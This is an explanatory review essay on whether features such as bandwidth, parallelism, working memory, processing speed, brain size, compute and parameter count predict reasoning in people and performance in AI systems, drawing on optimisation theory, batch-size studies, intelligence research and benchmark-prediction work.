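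His readers' attempts to refute this led him to a counterexample. Suppose a gate lets a million-bit message through only if it comes with the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10^15 tries, and so has about a billionth of a bit of control on average. Seeing the password raises this to a million bits, so each of the 50 observed bits adds 20,000 bits of control on average.

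Observing even a single bit can greatly increase a system's control. If a million-bit message gets through only when its last digit matches a hidden coin toss, half of all messages fail. Seeing the coin raises the sender's control from about 500,000 bits to almost a million. Wentworth came to expect that observing one bit can at most roughly double control, because a system that can't observe the bit can guess it and be right half the time. Nobody in the discussion proved this, and some readers doubted that there was any limit. A simple doubling rule can't be quite right, since seeing the switch in the earlier example increased control from zero to one bit.

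The counterexamples don't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measure the reduction in uncertainty. Wentworth instead counts how many outcomes a system can choose between, and a password can increase that number enormously.

One reader objected that the world doesn't generally work like a lock, where a tiny secret gives access to something huge. Another comment gave a real example: knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce vast amounts of food and explosives. Someone replied that this is knowledge of natural laws, not of the current state of the world. That distinction seems right, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because a bandwidth measurement gives the number of bits a system receives per second, not whether they include the password, the catalyst or nothing useful.

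### Why parallel search can fail to save time

The sequence lock is artificial, but mathematicians have found the same obstacle in the much more practical problem of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The surface may have any number of dimensions, one for each quantity the optimiser can adjust. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below the surface. The optimiser can pick a location and learn the height and slope there. In the early 1990s Arkadi Nemirovski asked how many rounds the search takes if the optimiser can examine many locations in each round.

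The standard method, gradient descent, examines one location per round and moves downhill. If the surface's steepness is at most 1 and the search area has a radius of 1, it takes about 1/ε² rounds to reach a point within ε of the minimum height. That is about 100 rounds for ε = 0.1 and a million for ε = 0.001.

To show that parallel checks may not help, Nemirovski constructed a surface with a series of hidden directions. The optimiser has to move along all of them to reach the bottom, but the slope at any location reveals only one. The later directions have a slight handicap, so each one shows up only after the optimiser has found those before it. The optimiser can't guess ahead because there are far too many possible directions. In a million dimensions, a guess is typically almost at right angles to the hidden direction, so a million checks in one round would all reveal the same next direction.

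*Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) strengthened this result. The paper adds a kind of wall to the surface, which hides the directions from nearly all checks outside a small central region. With *d* dimensions, no method can do much better than gradient descent until the number of rounds reaches about √*d*. Nemirovski's construction had shown this only up to about the cube root of *d*. For a million dimensions, this raises the limit from about 100 rounds to about 1,000, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. The result holds even if the number of checks per round is any fixed power of *d*.

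Beyond that limit, parallelism does reduce the number of rounds. Bubeck and colleagues also found a method that takes about *d*^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. For a million dimensions and an accuracy of 0.001, it takes about 10,000 rounds instead of a million, but the guarantee allows for about 10^16 checks in total, ten billion times as many as gradient descent needs. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that no parallel method could use substantially fewer rounds, and *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) lists a matching lower bound among the known results.

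With enough checkers, you could cover the whole search area with a fine grid and finish in one round. But a grid with ten settings in each of 100 dimensions has 10^100 points. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) reports Nemirovski's conjecture that, for one version of the problem, *K* checks per round can reduce the number of rounds only by a factor of about log *K*. The sequence lock has the same relationship between checks per round and number of rounds.

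Parallel checks help far more with some other problems. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski, 2018) contrasts these results with combinatorial optimisation, such as choosing the best subset of a collection, where researchers had recently found exponential reductions in parallel running time. The number of dimensions can also determine whether parallel checks help. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) shows that on surfaces that may be slightly dented, they bring no significant improvement if the number of dimensions is high enough. In one dimension, the optimiser can use the order of the points on a line to narrow down the search quickly, and parallel checks make it faster still.

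All these lower bounds are for the worst surfaces mathematicians could devise. A typical surface may be easier, and an optimiser that knows something about the surface in advance may not need to discover everything from heights and slopes. Using fewer rounds also doesn't always reduce the time proportionally, because the optimiser may have to do long calculations between rounds. *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) counts these calculations separately from the rounds.

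### A measured trade-off in training neural networks

Training a neural network is also a matter of going downhill step by step, although the surface isn't convex. The height is the loss, a measure of how bad the network's predictions are. At each step, the computer works out the slope from a batch of training examples and adjusts the parameters. Different chips can process the examples in a batch at the same time, but each step has to wait for the one before, so the batch size determines how much of the work can be done in parallel.

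A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the slope, just as a poll of ten voters gives a noisy estimate of an election result. Increasing the batch size improves the estimate a lot at first, but hardly at all once the estimate is nearly exact.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that this simple relationship fits most training runs well:

(*S*/*S*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*E*/*E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

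*S* is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and *E* is the number of examples processed in those steps. *S*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest steps needed with enormous batches, and *E*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest examples needed with tiny ones. The curve is a hyperbola, so *S* can approach its minimum only if *E* becomes very large, and vice versa. The critical batch size is *E*ₘᵢₙ/*S*ₘᵢₙ.

Suppose the minimums are 10,000 steps and 10 million examples, which makes the critical batch size 1,000. With batches of that size, training takes 20,000 steps and 20 million examples. Both are twice their minimum, so each bracket equals 1 and the equation holds. Other batch sizes give:

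| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 makes training 5.5 times as fast, if each step takes the same time, and less than doubles the total work. Increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 saves only 8% of the steps and takes about nine times as much work. The equation is equivalent to *S* = *S*ₘᵢₙ + *E*ₘᵢₙ/*B*, where *B* is the batch size. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with a fixed part and a part that shrinks as parallelism grows.

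McCandlish and colleagues report critical batch sizes from 20, for a network that compresses and reconstructs images of house numbers, to at least 10 million, for agents that play the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a training run. They could predict it to within about a factor of ten from the gradient noise scale, which compares how much the slope varies between examples with how steep it is on average. Someone could therefore estimate how much parallelism a training run can use, but the estimate depends on the task and the stage of training as well as the hardware.

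*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. It measured the limit directly for two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, by continuing training from saved versions with several batch sizes and finding the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. Over the course of training, the limit started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The paper's definition of the limit is stricter than the original one, which accepts twice the minimum number of examples. A stricter definition lowers the limit, so the change in definition can't explain why the noise scale was too low.

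Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with batches that grew in line with these measurements. It needed 43% fewer steps than with small batches throughout and reached a slightly lower loss. However, the small-batch model was slightly better at predicting the right answers to standard benchmark questions. Training with large batches from the start needed 75% fewer steps and ended with only a marginally worse loss, so a developer who prioritises speed might reasonably prefer it.

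*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hyperbola still fits language models reasonably well, except at very small batch sizes. It also reports that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. With 100 times as much data, a developer can therefore use about ten times as much parallelism efficiently, but training still takes about ten times as many steps.

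The hyperbola can stop fitting when developers change the training method. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a now common schedule that keeps the size of the adjustments constant for most of the run. Small batches used less data to reach an easy target, as the hyperbola predicts, but large batches used less data to reach a harder one. Below a minimum batch size, the model couldn't reach the target, however many steps it took.

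Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, objects that the hyperbola makes a batch of one the most efficient use of data, which contradicts experience. He proposes a formula for the loss instead:

loss = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*M*^β + *c*/*K*^γ

*N* is the number of parameters, *M* is the number of tokens per batch, and *K* is the number of steps. The other symbols are constants fitted to past training runs. The formula comes close to calculating results from features, since it has separate terms for storage, parallelism and the number of serial steps. On one collection of training runs, it gave almost the same best batch sizes as a search that used much more compute.

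The constants differed considerably between two collections of runs, probably because the developers had trained the models differently. In one collection, *L*₀ came out close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough training could predict text almost perfectly. That can't be right, because people could often have continued the same text differently. Schaipp takes this as a sign that the formula doesn't fully capture the effect of model size.

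## Do such features predict how well people reason?

Among people, working memory predicts reasoning much better than speed or brain size does. The strength of the link is disputed, with estimates that working memory accounts for anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the differences in reasoning. The link may not be causal, since training people's working memory has hardly improved their reasoning.

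The table below gives the main estimates. The figures for working memory come from three analyses published in 2005 and reviewed in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023). The figures for reaction time come from *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008), which combined 172 studies of mental speed, covering 53,542 participants. The figures for brain volume come from *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022).

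| Feature | Evidence | Correlation with intelligence or reasoning | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (Ackerman and colleagues) | 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
| Working memory (Kane and colleagues) | 14 data sets | 0.72 | 52% |
| Working memory (Oberauer and colleagues) | Re-analysis of Ackerman's data | 0.85 | 72% |
| Reaction time, one possible signal | Part of the 172 studies | −0.22 | 5% |
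| Reaction time, eight possible signals | Part of the 172 studies | −0.40 | 16% |
| Brain volume, healthy people | 123 samples, 23,403 people | 0.24 | 6% |

The correlations for reaction time are negative because faster people have shorter times.

### How strong is the link with working memory?

The boldest claim is in Kyllonen and Christal's *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990). They tested four samples of 412 to 723 people and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between reasoning and working memory. But some of their tests of the two were similar, which may have inflated the correlations. One reasoning question asked for the average working day of someone who had worked 16½ hours over five days. A working-memory question asked for the value of A, given that A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8. As Hagemann and colleagues point out, people who are good at arithmetic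 will do better on both.

The three analyses from 2005 differ mainly in what they correlate. Phillip Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests. Each test also measures narrower skills, such as ease with numbers or shapes, which weakens its correlation with other tests. The other two groups used factor analysis to estimate what several working-memory tests have in common, and correlated that with what several reasoning tests have in common.

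This difference alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose working memory and reasoning ability correlate at 0.85, and a test of each correlates at 0.75 with the ability it is meant to measure. The two tests will then correlate at 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.48.

So both figures can be right. The higher one is relevant to whether working memory and reasoning are nearly the same ability, and the lower one to how well a single test score predicts another. Even 0.48 is too high for many short tasks. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* reports that early studies comparing one simple task with one intelligence test typically found about 10% shared variance.

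The dispute continued in 2025. Burgoyne and colleagues (2025) compared *n*-back tasks with complex span tasks, in which people memorise a list while doing something else between the items, such as checking sums. Together, the tasks explained 68% of the variance in fluid intelligence. Of those 68 percentage points, 24 were unique to the *n*-back tasks, 14 were unique to the span tasks, and 30 could be credited to either. Oliver Wilhelm and colleagues replied with a model in which a single working-memory factor correlates with fluid intelligence at 0.97, and so explains 94% of its variance. Burgoyne and colleagues object that this model allows for shared quirks in some pairs of tests but not in other, similar pairs.

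If Burgoyne and colleagues are right, "working memory" is more than one feature even in people. They think complex span mostly tests how well someone holds on to information, while *n*-back also requires quickly letting go of outdated information.

### Speed

Reaction-time tests usually ask people to press a button when a light comes on. With one light there is nothing to decide, but with eight lights, each with its own button, the person has to identify the one that came on, which takes three bits of information. In 1952 William Hick found that reaction time rises in a nearly straight line with the number of bits.

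The slope of that line is the closest measure psychologists have of a person's bandwidth. Someone who takes 300 milliseconds with one light and 750 with eight needs 150 milliseconds per bit, so they process about 6.7 bits per second. In 1964, the German psychologist Erwin Roth tested 58 people and found that the slope correlated with intelligence at −0.39, but raw reaction times did not. *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) describes how this finding revived interest in mental speed. However, later studies found that average reaction times predict test scores better than the slope does.

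Psychologists also measure inspection time, which is how briefly someone can see an image and still reliably make a simple judgement about it, such as which of two lines is longer. People can take as long as they like to answer, so slow movements don't affect the result.

None of these tests measures serial speed itself, since someone could be faster because each step is faster or because they need fewer steps.

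### Brain size

Nobody can count the synapses in a living person's brain, so researchers use total brain volume as a proxy for quantities such as storage and parallelism. A 1991 study using brain scans found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ. Larger studies have since lowered the estimate to 0.24 for healthy people. At that correlation, people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would score 3.6 IQ points above the mean on average.

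Pietschnig and colleagues tried many reasonable ways of selecting and combining the studies. The correlation was always positive, between 0.10 and 0.37. It was 0.31 for the tests that measure *g* best. Correcting for samples with an unusual spread of scores raised the overall correlation to 0.29, but studies with stronger correlations seem more likely to be published, which would inflate this figure. They conclude that the number of neurons alone is unlikely to explain much of the difference in people's intelligence, and suggest looking at finer details, such as the thickness of the cortex and the condition of the brain's wiring.

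### Several features at once

Working memory and speed overlap, so comparing them fairly requires measuring both in the same people. Mashburn and colleagues describe two such studies with opposite results.

Andrew Conway and colleagues measured speed, working memory and simple short-term memory in 2002. They removed the part of the working-memory scores shared with short-term memory, which should leave mostly the ability to control attention. This remainder strongly predicted fluid intelligence, with a standardised effect of 0.60, and speed added nothing significant to the prediction.

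In 2019 Gidon Frischkorn and colleagues found that speed was moderately related to both working memory and intelligence, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 in absolute value. Their measures of attention control were hardly related to each other or to the other measures.

The two studies measured attention control very differently. Frischkorn and colleagues partly relied on how much longer people take to respond to a symbol when the symbols around it conflict with it. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, warn that tasks like this were designed to compare experimental conditions and are poor at measuring differences between people. Frischkorn and colleagues' 2019 result is therefore weak evidence against attention control, but decent evidence that speed matters. Mashburn and colleagues conclude that attention is more fundamental than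 speed, but their conclusion isn't neutral, because their co-author Engle has worked on the attention theory since the 1990s.

It is also uncertain whether the amount a person can hold in mind matters much by itself. Repeating digits backwards is almost twice as good an indicator of intelligence as repeating them forwards, though both tasks can use the same number of digits. In *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, Lee and Engle (2026) argue that much of the predictive power of working-memory tests comes from measuring how well people control their attention, such as by keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Some studies have instead found that storage predicts reasoning and attention control doesn't. Lee and Engle reply that those studies tested attention too narrowly, or used tasks that also involve processing as measures of storage.

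In *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, Li and Birney (2026) ran an experiment with 146 people, varying how many relations participants had to combine and how much they had to control their attention. The two demands were crucial to fluid intelligence only in combination.

This fits poorly with a profile of resources, because controlling attention is more like a method for using limited memory well than a quantity.

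### Does training working memory improve reasoning?

A correlation of 0.85 between working memory and reasoning would also appear if good reasoning improved working memory, or if some people tried harder on every test. If a larger working memory causes better reasoning, enlarging it should improve people's reasoning.

An early trial suggested that training working memory improves reasoning. Participants practised a demanding *n*-back task for 25 minutes a day, for 8 to 19 days, and then did better on a matrix reasoning test than a comparison group. That group had done no training, so expectations or motivation could explain some of the difference. In a later trial, one group did 20 sessions of *n*-back and another did 20 sessions of searching for items in pictures. Both groups got much better at their own task, but the *n*-back group's scores fell slightly on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence.

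Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 87 training studies in 2016. Compared with groups that practised something else, people who trained their working memory improved by:

- about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones
- about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks
- less than 0.1 on average on tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

On the IQ scale, these gains would be 12, 4.5 and less than 1.5 points. If the 4.5-point gain (0.3 standard deviations) were a real gain in capacity, and capacity fully explained the correlation of 0.72, reasoning should have improved by 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.2 standard deviations. That is more than twice the improvement the studies found.

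The training may never have increased anyone's memory capacity, though. People could have learned tricks, such as grouping items, that help only with memory tasks. The programmes were also short, often about ten hours. Some longer programmes with a variety of tasks had promising early results, but another, which lasted five weeks, had no sizeable effect on other abilities. So the results are stronger evidence against the idea that memory practice makes people smarter than against the idea that memory limits reasoning.

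Researchers can reduce the working memory available for reasoning more easily than they can increase it, by giving people a second task. In an early experiment, people judged sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" against a pair of letters while repeating something aloud. They were slower when repeating six random digits than when saying "the, the, the". Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 people a matrix test together with one of four secondary tasks. Scores were lower when the secondary task occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. Occupying it explained 15% of the variance in matrix scores and 40% of the variance in working-memory span.

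Hagemann and colleagues infer that working memory affects reasoning, but that reasoning must also depend on other things. The first inference is convincing. The two percentages are hard to compare, because they also depend on how noisy each test is, and only about 15 people did each task.

### Four explanations of *g*

The oldest explanation for why such different abilities correlate is that they have a common cause. Spearman thought *g* was something real that affects performance on every test, and others have since identified it with speed, working memory or brain size. If this is right, a profile of someone's separate abilities would add little information beyond their IQ, and practising one ability wouldn't improve the others unless it changed the cause. The main objection is that after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the cause is.

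Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that every test *samples* many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because tests use some of the same ones. Suppose there are 100 independent processes of equal importance and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no process is general. On this view, the real separable features are the small processes, not the abilities that tests are named after. Critics reply that some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*, which is odd if those tests use few processes.

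*Mutualism* holds that abilities help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe this with equations borrowed from ecology. For two abilities that help each other equally, growth stops when:

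*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *M* × *x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *M* × *x*₁

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the final levels of the two abilities, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are their limits (the levels each would reach alone), and *M* is how strongly each ability helps the other. If the limits are 10 and 6 and *M* is 0.2, the final levels are about 11.7 and 8.3. If the limits vary equally but independently between people, the final levels correlate at 0.38. The limits are separable in this model, but each affects both abilities. Weak links are enough to produce this correlation, so mutualism can also fit the training results. With *M* at 0.2, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would raise reasoning by only about 0.06.

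*Process overlap theory*, which Conway and colleagues defend, is a modern version of sampling. Most reasoning problems need some of the same attention processes, along with others specific to words, shapes or numbers. A strength in one domain can't make up for a weakness in another. Researchers can therefore measure the features separately, but the value of improving one depends on the others. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attention part will solve 45% of such puzzles. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%, while a 90% chance of managing the attention part would raise it to 81%.

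Correlations between test scores can't show which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a simple mutualism model and a model with one common cause predict exactly the same correlations. More than one explanation could be true.

### Why the human results don't extend to much larger changes

The correlation between two measures depends on how much the people tested differ. In 1901 Clark Wissler found that reaction times and other simple tests were unrelated to the grades of Columbia University students, which discouraged this kind of research for decades. One likely reason for his result is that Columbia's students were an elite group with similar abilities. If two measures normally correlate at 0.6, the correlation falls to about 0.35 in a group selected to have half the usual spread on the first measure, even though each extra point on it still predicts the same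 increase in the second.

A feature can therefore be essential and still predict almost nothing. Nearly everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs explains very little of the variation in running speed. Similarly, neurons might severely limit how fast people think, but studies of individual differences won't reveal this limit if everyone's neurons are about equally slow.

People also share the same basic brain design, so the method stays roughly constant while the features vary a little. Brain design differs across species, and size is a poor guide to how well they reason. Sperm whales, for example, have much larger brains than people. Even with the design held constant, we can't tell from the human data how far the trend continues. If the standard deviation of brain volume is about a tenth of the average, a brain 1,000 times the average size would be 9,990 standard deviations above it.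 Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.24 and by 15 IQ points per standard deviation gives a meaningless predicted IQ of about 36,000.

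## Do such features predict how well AI systems perform?

Computation and size predict performance well among AI systems built in the same way, often over wider ranges than anyone could study in people. Among systems built differently, though, a system that is larger or uses more computation can perform worse. Profiles of abilities better predict which questions a language model will answer correctly, but the evidence comes mostly from exam-style questions. Researchers know much less about how well profiles predict performance on real work.

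### Computation and playing strength

Games are the clearest case, because the goal is fixed and strength is easy to measure. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained programs of different sizes, for different lengths of time, to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. All the programs learned by playing against themselves. On each board size, strength stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and finally levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, doubling the computation therefore added about 150 points, enough to win roughly 70% of games against the weaker version.

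The pattern also held across board sizes. Adding one row and one column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so Jones could predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones.

More training could also make up for less computation during the game. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the computation per move to play equally well, and this trade-off held until the program was hardly searching ahead at all.

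Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar regularities for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). Their later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), describes games in which making the networks larger did not make them stronger. In these games, end-of-game positions were unusually common in the training data. The larger networks seem to have concentrated on those positions and got worse at the opening, where good moves matter more. So even with the same method, extra capacity helps only if training directs it to something useful.

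Changing the method can matter far more than changing the hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that the modern chess program Stockfish, running on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, would match Deep Blue, the 1997 supercomputer. Someone comparing only the hardware would have expected Deep Blue to win easily. Chess programs based on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow hardware than traditional ones did, so which program plays better can depend on the computer that runs it.

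### Parameters and tokens in language models

Language models show the same pattern. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly by Meta's Llama 3 models and by a family of smaller reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

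| Parameters (billions) | Llama 3 | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | |
| 1.5 | | 35.3% |
| 3 | 37.8% | |
| 7 | | 55.5% |
| 11 | 46.3% | |
| 14 | | 69.8% |
| 32 | | 74.8% |
| 90 | 64.5% | |
| 405 | 68.3% | |

The larger model always did better within each family, but size predicted performance poorly across families. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters slightly outperformed the Llama model with 405 billion, which is 29 times as large. Part of the explanation is that the distilled models took more serial steps per question by writing out their reasoning. Their training also differed, and the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

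The most extreme mismatch is Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. It answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, fewer than the smallest Llama model. Davinci-002 wasn't trained to follow instructions, and models like it often repeated the question instead of answering it, so it may have stored much relevant knowledge that the test didn't reveal.

Zhou and colleagues looked at separate abilities and found that size mostly determined how much knowledge the models had. Written reasoning helped with logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, questions about what other people believe. Storage and serial steps thus seem to affect partly different abilities, which gives some support for listing them separately.

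Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reported an unusually strong link between resource use and performance on BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance by itself. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

This result makes sense for the task, because a system that uses more tokens can read more pages and usually recognises the right answer when it finds it. The search is therefore more like the random tries at a bridge design than a hard proof. The 80% also depends on which systems Anthropic compared. If they had differed more in quality and less in token use, tokens would have explained a smaller share. In the same account, Anthropic reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance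 more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### Better algorithms change what computation is worth

A forecaster who relies on training computation also needs to know how quickly algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 3 × 10^23. Two models trained two years apart with equal computation would therefore perform very differently.

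Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that outperformed every earlier model, and outside estimates of their training computation were usually too high. People who estimate a model's training computation from its performance will guess too high if they underestimate how much algorithms have improved.

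Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two views are compatible because researchers need computation to find and test better algorithms. Computation may therefore predict a company's progress over several years better than it predicts the quality of any one model.

The pace of algorithmic progress can also change. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well its models predicted the company's own code after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Extrapolating from the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction of the same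 size takes a larger multiple of the computation.

These data come from one company and one kind of text, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into better work. They still make it risky to assume that the relationship between computation and results is constant.

### Predicting answers from what a question demands

A model's resources and average scores do little to predict which questions it will get right. Dhar and colleagues found that how models compared on the ARC puzzles didn't reliably predict how they compared at answering science questions, extracting names from text or programming. Describing the questions as carefully as the models might improve predictions.

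*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) takes this approach in three steps.

The first step is to rate what each question demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. In one question, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look may rate a 4 for modelling other minds but a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

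GPT-4o rated the questions, because rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales requires 289,944 judgements. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so they would have needed roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours for the full set. On a sample of 900 ratings, GPT-4o agreed well with the consensus of five of the study's authors.

The levels are meant to have a fixed meaning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. If this held exactly, the scales would have the true zero and comparable steps that IQ lacks. Zhou and colleagues aim for level 4 to be twice as demanding as level 2, but they haven't yet calibrated the levels by testing people.

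The second step is to fit a profile for each model. For example, to measure knowledge of natural science, one takes the questions on which no other demand is higher and plots the share of correct answers at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. The largest Llama model scored 4.3 on this scale and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If someone repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

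Comparing the profile with the demands can explain results that look contradictory. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning from examples. It did as follows on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.5% | Typically 2, 1 and 0 on these three scales |
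| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Lower on these three scales than OlymMATH Hard |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4, sometimes 5, on some of these scales |

The profile gives a fair idea of which problems will be too hard for this model, though there is no single answer to whether it "can reason".

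The third step is to predict a model's result on each new question. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learned from the model's past results how the chance of success depends on the 18 demands and on how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with two programs that made predictions from the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the other was a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers.

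Good predictions need both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a better chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates, so an error of 0.01 means the predictions are off by about one percentage point. Each cell below gives discrimination, then calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

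| New questions from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as in training | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.03 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.05 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.11 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at telling likely successes from likely failures. The ratings' advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, and on entirely new benchmarks the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the advantage over the fine-tuned model is much clearer in calibration than in discrimination. Calibration may be more useful in practice, because a company can plan around a system if it knows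 the system fails on 20% of cases of a certain type, even if nobody can tell which of those cases will go wrong.

Training a predictor on the demand ratings was also much faster than fine-tuning Llama. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took 4 seconds per model, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on one graphics chip.

Each predictor is trained on the past answers of the model it predicts, so it can predict how GPT-4o will do on a new exam but not how next year's model will do. Discrimination also fell more for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, dropping from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the collection had few questions hard enough for o1. Models have improved a great deal since then.

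Some of the predictive accuracy comes from features of the questions that have little to do with thinking. Zhou and colleagues say length, unfamiliarity and guessability account for an important share of the predictability. For example, ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get completely right than one sum, although they require no more mathematical ability, and multiple-choice questions are easier to guess. Using only the six most informative of the 19 ratings gave nearly the same accuracy on these benchmarks.

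The 2025 version leaves working memory and processing speed off the list as "not very insightful for AI systems". That may be right for predicting answers to short text questions, but it is less convincing for a job that takes hours and fills the context window.

### From exam questions to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to apply the method to workplace tasks. They started with 18 abilities, this time including working memory, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate nearly 20,000 benchmark questions by how much of each ability they require.

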